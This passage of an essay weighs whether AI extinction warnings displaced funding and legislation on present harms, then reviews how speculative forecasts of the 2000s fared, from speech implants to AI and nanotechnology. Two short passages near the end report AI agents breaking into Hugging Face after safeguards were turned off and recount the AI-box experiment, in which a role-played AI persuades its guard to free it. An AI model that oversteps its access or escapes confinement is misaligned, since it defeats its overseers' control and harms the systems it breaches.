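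All of these studies used articles published before September 2026. Coverage since Coxon's resignation may be quite different, and it would test the critics' claim better than coverage from 2022 to 2024.

### Where the money went

If concern about extinction had diverted money from work on present harms, some of the small organisations that do this work should have lost funding. Two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, support several of them. The table compares the foundations' grants to these organisations before and around the time of the 2023 extinction warnings, with the yearly average in brackets.

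| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years ($114,000) | $1.33 million over three years ($443,000) |
| Ford, to Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years ($333,000) | $1.1 million over two years ($550,000) |
| MacArthur, to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years ($100,000) | $350,000 over two years ($175,000) |

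Every yearly average rose. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the increases may partly reflect decisions made before the warnings, but later announcements also suggest growth. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025, a group of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year programme with $500 million to spend, or an average of $100 million a year.

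Funding for AI safety also grew. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, for years the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, invited applications for about $40 million in funding for technical safety research. That July, the British government's AI Security Institute and partners announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

These figures do not show that present harms now receive more than twice as much money as safety. Open Philanthropy's $40 million was for one round of grants in one field, while Humanity AI also pays for work on education and the arts. Neither figure includes AI companies' spending on their own safety staff, which is probably large. There is no agreed yearly total for either kind of work, and some projects, such as independent audits, belong to both.

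Even reliable totals would not show whether one kind of funding displaced the other, because ChatGPT brought new money to almost everything connected with AI. Suppose two groups of foundations each spent $20 million a year on present harms before 2023, and only one group then started a safety programme.

| | Present harms, before | Present harms, after | Safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations that started a safety programme | $20 million | $23 million | $10 million |
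| Foundations that did not | $20 million | $26 million | $0 |

Both groups now spend more on present harms. But if the foundations with a safety programme would otherwise have behaved like the others, they would have spent $26 million on them, $3 million more than they did. Their $10 million for safety would then have displaced that $3 million, a displacement rate of 30 percent. The grants from Ford and MacArthur provide only before-and-after figures, with no comparison group, so they rule out a collapse in funding but not a loss of this kind.

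Funding for AI safety may also displace funding for causes other than AI ethics. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, also funds work on malaria and farm animal welfare. If it had never taken up AI safety, that money might well have gone to mosquito nets. A critic can still object to that, but on behalf of children with malaria rather than people whom software has treated unfairly.

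Political decisions have probably reduced research on present harms more than talk of extinction has. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling hundreds of grants, many of them on misinformation or diversity, because they no longer matched its priorities, a reason unrelated to superintelligence.

### What legislators did

Displacement is more plausible in legislatures than in public opinion because legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. The British summit of November 2023 fits this description. Three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers linked to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers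 said that present harms were better left to national governments and to international talks already under way.

Between June and November 2023, while the extinction warnings were still recent, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and the labelling of AI-generated content. This suggests that the warnings did not displace concern about present-day technology, but it is weak evidence, because introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time and most bills go no further.

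Enacted laws are a better guide to what legislators treated as important. The table lists some of the main measures that the European Union and three American states adopted, brought into force or postponed in 2025 and 2026. "Frontier risks" means catastrophic dangers from the most capable models.

| Place | Measure | Status | Mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, with extra safety duties for the most capable | Apply since August 2025 | Both |
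| EU | Duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Present harms |
| EU | Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Applies from December 2026 | Present harms |
| California | SB 53, on safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Frontier risks |
| California | SB 243, on chatbots that act as companions | In force since January 2026 | Present harms |
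| California | Duty to label AI-generated content | Postponed from January to August 2026 | Present harms |
| New York | RAISE Act, on safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 | Frontier risks |
| New York | Duty of companion chatbots to respond to talk of suicide | In force since November 2025 | Present harms |
| New York | Duty to tell customers when software sets prices from their personal data | In force since November 2025 | Present harms |
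| Illinois | Ban on therapy by AI | In force since August 2025 | Present harms |

The European delay is the critics' best example. Rules for software that decides who gets a job or a loan were postponed by sixteen months, while the duties for the most capable models had started on time. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices also got an extra year, until August 2028. Yet the law that postponed these duties also created the ban on intimate imagery, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and that ban addresses a present harm.

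Events unrelated to extinction may be enough to explain both the delay and the ban. The European Commission said that the technical standards companies needed to comply with were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for more time. The ban followed public anger after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent.

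In California, the answer depends on which year one considers. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers similar dangers, and vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. The 2024 decisions alone might suggest that concern about present harms had displaced concern about catastrophic risks. Those two 2025 decisions might suggest the reverse, although he also signed a law that year on companion chatbots, a present-day technology.

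The table cannot prove a cause in either direction, because nobody knows what California would have passed without the extinction warnings. Counting the rows would not help, because the table is a selection and a European law that covers hiring, credit and policing matters far more than a state rule about price notices. The table also records results but not the time legislators spent. If a committee spent three months on a frontier bill that failed and an afternoon on a deepfake law that passed, only the deepfake law would appear.

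### A study that could detect displacement

To study budgets, researchers could make the imaginary comparison between two groups of foundations with real data. They would collect every AI grant from perhaps fifty foundations over ten years, and have people unaware of the study's purpose classify each as work on present harms, future risks or both. Because foundations started safety programmes in different years, and some never did, the researchers could check whether spending on present harms grew more slowly after a programme began than it did at similar foundations without one. This spending would need to have followed the same trend in both groups beforehand, since a foundation that was already losing interest in bias might start a safety programme for that reason.

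The data would also have to include spending outside AI. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether a safety programme took money from work on bias or from work on malaria.

Researchers could run an experiment on legislatures. They could randomly choose half of the 99 American state legislative chambers and offer their committee leaders a briefing on catastrophic risks from AI, then offer leaders in the other half an equally long briefing on an unrelated subject, such as road repair. Over the next year, they would count the hours of hearings each half held on hiring software, deepfakes and other present harms. Choosing at random would rule out most other explanations, because a scandal like Grok's would be as likely to influence one half as the other.

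With only 99 chambers, the experiment would need to be as sensitive as possible. If chambers spend an average of ten hours a year on present harms, with a standard deviation of six, a study of this size could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.4 hours or more, a third of the total. Adjusting for each chamber's hours in the previous year might lower that threshold to about 2.4 hours. A fall of one hour would go unnoticed unless researchers repeated the experiment over several years or added legislatures in other countries.

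The researchers would also have to count the total hours spent on AI. If the briefed chambers held more hearings on extinction and just as many on present harms, the extra time would have come from other subjects, such as roads or farming. The critics would be right about legislatures if the briefed chambers spent fewer hours on hiring software and deepfakes while their total hours on AI stayed about the same.

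## How the speculative forecasts of the 2000s turned out

Diverting attention from the present to the future does harm only if the future deserves that attention less. In 2007 Nordmann told ethicists to leave incredible futures alone. This advice helps only if they can recognise such futures in advance. Nordmann discussed at least eight prospects that he thought people believed in too readily, and almost twenty years later anyone can check how well he chose them.

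### Speech implants

Nordmann's most precise example was the workshop forecast about paralysed patients who communicated by spelling. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the workshop predicted that they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that spelling was a step towards communicating thoughts at all. He said that a thought has meaning, and that it was unclear whether centuries of attempts to locate thoughts in the brain had made any progress.

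In 2020, patients with brain implants still communicated by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard to spell out words. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* gives the best average speed as 39 correct characters a minute, or about 8 words. A man who imagined writing with a pen later reached 18 words a minute. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so the forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

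Researchers then tried a method in which the patient attempts to say the words aloud or mouths them silently. Electrodes record from the area of the brain that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimates which speech sound the patient is attempting, and a language model works out the most probable words. Willett, Kunz and colleagues tested this on a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, 2023). She reached 62 words a minute, though with many errors. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* describes a second implant, which reached 78 words a minute the same year.

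Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, then cut errors to one word in forty for a man with ALS. He used the system at home from the start, and his carers later learned to do the daily setup, which took about 20 minutes, without the researchers. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. At home he averaged 56 words a minute. He rated 53 percent of his sentences as completely right at first and corrected another 13 percent himself.

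The table converts these speeds into Nordmann's units. He counted 40 bits as five letters, or 8 bits a letter, and the conversion assumes 4.7 letters a word.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, 2006 | 1 | 40 | not comparable |
| Typing with a cursor, around 2020 | 8 | 310 | counts correct letters only |
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 720 | 6% of letters |
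| Attempted speech, 2023 (125,000-word vocabulary) | 62 | 2,300 | 24% |
| Attempted speech, 2023 (1,024-word vocabulary) | 78 | 2,900 | 25% |
| Attempted speech, 2024 (125,000 words) | 32 | 1,200 | 2.5% |
| Silent attempted speech, 2026 (125,000 words) | 50 | 1,900 | 3.5% |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 6,000 | |

Speed would have had to double about every two years to go from 40 bits a minute in 2006 to 6,000 in 2020, but it doubled about every three years between 2006 and 2023. Growth was much faster between 2002 and 2006, when speed rose by 38 bits a minute. If that growth rate had continued, patients would now be producing 128 million bits a minute. If speed had instead kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would be producing only 230. The man with ALS produces about 2,100 at home, so both projections were far off.

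Speed has not risen since 2023, but the newer implants are far more useful because they make fewer errors. If errors fall on words at random, a ten-word sentence has a 7 percent chance of being decoded without error at the 2023 error rate of 24 percent, and a 70 percent chance at 3.5 percent. Speed also depends on the size of the vocabulary. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists an implant that reached 91 words a minute when the patient chose among 50 set phrases, but 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. For this reason, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, warn against judging a speed without its vocabulary and error rate. The results in the table from 2023 onwards come from only three patients.

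All three had lost the ability to speak clearly, so the implants restored an ability rather than enhancing one. Before his operation, the man with ALS could communicate about 7 correct words a minute to people used to his speech. A healthy person would gain little from brain surgery that let them communicate at a third of their normal speed. Nordmann expected this because he thought devices worn outside the body would improve so quickly that healthy people would never have a good reason to buy an implant.

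He was therefore right about the date and, so far, about enhancement. His argument about meaning was less successful. These implants detect attempts to move the mouth and don't find thoughts in the brain, but they still let patients say what they were thinking without engineers having to settle what a thought is.

### Private thoughts and unwelcome diagnoses

Nordmann also criticised people who worried that machines connected to the brain would read minds. One of his examples was a 2006 conference at which lawyers and data-protection experts discussed whether brain images needed privacy protection.

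In 2025 this worry became practical for people with speech implants. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues studied four patients in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) and found that imagined speech produced a weaker version of the same brain activity as attempted speech. When two of the patients imagined whole sentences, a decoder got 26 to 54 percent of the words wrong.

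The researchers then looked for unprompted inner speech. They asked two patients to count shapes of a particular colour on a screen, without telling them how. The decoder produced numbers that tended to rise during each count, which suggests that it was picking up silent counting. But when patients thought about things like a favourite film quotation, it produced mostly gibberish.

Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. They trained one decoder to ignore imagined speech and made another wait until the user silently said a keyword. These safeguards support both sides of the argument about speculation. The researchers mention earlier discussion of mental privacy as a reason for studying the problem, so the discussion may have helped. But they could design a decoder that ignored imagined speech only because they had recordings showing how it differs from attempted speech, which nobody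 had in 2007.

The danger is still limited to people who have had surgery and helped train the decoder. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports the company Paradromics's claim that its wireless implant also works when the first trial patient only imagines speaking. Reading inner speech from outside the skull is much harder. Yang and colleagues describe an attempt to replicate published work using scalp electrodes, in which decoding was reliably better than chance for only about 36 percent of participants on average.

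Another of Nordmann's examples was the expectation that nanomedicine would reveal many diseases that doctors could not treat. He thought the example was popular because it flattered researchers by assuming they would succeed. Such confidence later proved badly misplaced at Theranos, which promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood collected in vials called "nanotainers". The company collapsed in 2018 after journalists and regulators found that its technology did not work as claimed. Ordinary genetic testing nevertheless raised the ethical problem of telling people about diseases that doctors cannot treat. In 2017 American regulators allowed 23andMe to tell its customers whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, which has no cure.

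### Intelligent machines within fifty years

In 2006 Bostrom wrote that imagining the world of 2050 without human-level AI required a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann accused him of moving from "we can't be sure it won't happen" to "it is as likely as not".

Nordmann's doubts were common at the time. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth project, organisers asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 percent said in more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

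The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from about 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September. Chen and colleagues think that AI already has human-level intelligence. Sceptics such as LeCun can accept every test score and still argue that the tests leave out too much.

Bostrom's fifty-year period ends in 2056, so nobody can yet say whether intelligent machines will arrive by then. But he claimed only that people should consider the possibility, and this now looks right, since serious researchers disagree about whether such machines already exist. Nordmann was also right that ignorance does not make an event 50 percent likely. Bostrom would have needed better evidence if he had wanted to give a probability.

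Experienced forecasters have also been too sceptical about AI. In a 2022 tournament, the 89 superforecasters who gave the 0.38 percent estimate for extinction also gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in the tournament gave 8.6 percent. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

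Optimists have made equally bad mistakes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals now use many programs that examine scans, yet they still struggle to hire enough radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and talk to other doctors, so a program could read X-rays better than they do without replacing them.

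Neither technical expertise nor a good forecasting record was a reliable guide to which AI forecasts deserved belief. Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, but he was wrong about a job he did not know well. The superforecasters, despite their good records, underestimated a technology that was changing quickly.

### Who answers for what a machine does

Nordmann also listed a proposal by the futurologist Ian Pearson and others to change criminal law so that courts could hold machines responsible for their actions. Machines now do harmful things that nobody specifically told them to do, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the useful questions afterwards were about people, such as who had turned off the usual safeguards.

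An earlier case shows that criminal blame can fall on the person supervising a machine. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the woman employed to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency later pleaded guilty to endangerment, an offence under ordinary law. Punishing the car would not have settled whether Uber had escaped too lightly.

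Speculation about holding machines responsible may have helped European lawmakers prepare. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" liable for damage. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use this status to avoid paying. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2024 the EU instead updated its rules on defective products to cover software, so that an injured person can claim from the manufacturer. Lawmakers had considered and dropped a bad idea before agents like OpenAI's existed, although they might have updated the product rules without that debate.

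Speculation about keeping an AI system confined was less useful in July 2026. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky ran an experiment in which he played a superintelligent AI locked in a computer and another person played its guard. Communicating only by text, he twice persuaded the guard to let him out. Many people have since discussed how an AI might persuade humans to release it. Despite those years of discussion, OpenAI, a leading AI company, failed to take a simple precaution and accidentally left its agents a way out, so they did not need to persuade anyone.

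### What has not arrived

The US-based Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted societies to prepare for an age of abundance in case molecular manufacturing arrived within 20 to 50 years. Nordmann cited this as another example of credulity. The earliest date in that forecast is now about a year away, and no laboratory has built even a crude general-purpose machine for making goods atom by atom. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the idea and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

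Chemists have made progress with molecular machines of a different kind. Three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecules with controllable moving parts, and other researchers fold strands of DNA into tiny boxes and hinges. These devices are closer to the soft machinery that Richard Jones recommended than to Drexler's rigid gears. Nanotechnology has probably affected ordinary people most so far through a material, the fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide that carry genetic instructions into cells in some of the Covid-19 vaccines. Health workers have given billions of doses of these vaccines. This fits Nordmann's complaint that talk of molecular manufacturing was overshadowing new materials.

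Ethicists who spent 2007 planning for global abundance have had no use for their plans. Studying how to test and distribute nanoparticle medicines would have prepared them for 2020, when regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which use lipid nanoparticles.

There has been even less progress toward indefinite life. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest confirmed human life. American life expectancy was about 78 in 2007 and again in 2023, after deaths from drugs and Covid-19 cancelled out earlier gains. In 2009 researchers reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of elderly male mice by 9 percent and elderly female mice by 14 percent. But no trial has shown that any drug slows ageing in healthy people.

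Aubrey de Grey said in 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be about 82, and nobody can confirm or refute the claim for more than nine centuries. Investors have nonetheless become more interested in research on ageing. Altos Labs, which tries to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Nordmann's rule of thumb is that a reasonable scenario supports research that somebody is already funding. Some hopes for longer life would now meet that standard, though biological research has not brought immortality noticeably closer.

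Nordmann also mentioned the hope that people would become entirely independent of their bodies, which is the aim of mind uploading. Nobody has uploaded a person or, as far as anyone can show, an animal. In 1986 biologists published a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of a small worm, but programmers still cannot reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it. In 2024 a large team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many.

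The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union supported the Human Brain Project, which he helped found, from 2013 to 2023. The project produced useful maps and software, but not an artificial brain.

Forecasts of this type still appear. The survey by Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for a company called Uploading Inc, ends with a five-level path from commands and language to "bidirectional cognitive exchange". Patients have already reached the level of language, but this is no better evidence that the final level will follow than the spelling speeds of 2002 and 2006 were for speech by 2020.

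### What eight examples can show

Nordmann's list gives mixed support to the idea that people can recognise when a predicted future is not credible. Fast communication through brain implants arrived late and only for patients, and a limited form of mind reading followed. Unwelcome diagnoses and machines that act in unexpected ways are now common. Whether human-level AI has arrived is disputed. Molecular manufacturing, indefinite lifespans and mind uploading have not arrived.

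Even a sceptic with perfect judgement would sometimes have been surprised. If by "incredible" Nordmann meant a one-in-ten chance of coming true within twenty years, and his eight examples were independent, there would still be a 57 percent chance that at least one came true. He never gave a probability, so nobody can say how many would have to come true to count against him.

He also chose the examples to illustrate bad arguments, not as a fair sample of forecasts. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, as the workshop's faulty extrapolation suggests. Engineers later used another method to achieve the possibility it raised. He could criticise only forecasts that somebody had made, so his list leaves out important technologies that no one foresaw.

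Most of the prospects that came at least partly true already had a modest working version in 2007. A few paralysed patients were spelling through implants, and doctors could test people for Huntington's disease, which is incurable. The prospects that have not come true had no such version. Nobody had slowed ageing in a human, built a simple molecular factory or uploaded a worm. This suggests that people should look for a working version before they spend time on the ethics of a powerful one, much as Nordmann asked them to look at present capabilities. The pattern is worth testing on other forecasts, because it is easy to find a pattern after learning the results. AI also fits it badly. In 2007 there was no obvious small version of a general-purpose AI system, yet within twenty years such systems were in everyday use.

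A better test would start with several hundred forecasts, each with a date and clear criteria for success. People would have to rate their credibility before the results were known, because anyone judging a 2006 forecast today is influenced by knowing about ChatGPT. Some suitable records exist. Since the early 1970s, for example, the Japanese government has surveyed large numbers of experts about when particular technologies will arrive.

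Researchers could then compare how often the two groups of forecasts came true. If people had called 200 forecasts incredible and about 10 came true, the label would deserve some trust. If 30 came true, the label would have been wrong three times as often, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. With only eight forecasts, the same rates would give expected totals of 0.4 and 1.2 successes, which researchers could not tell apart.

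They would also need to know how often forecasts that people had called credible came true. If 30 of 200 incredible forecasts and 35 of 200 credible ones came true, the label would be almost useless for deciding what to work on. If 120 of the credible ones came true, it would be a good first filter, though ethicists would still have to make exceptions for unlikely events that could do enormous harm.
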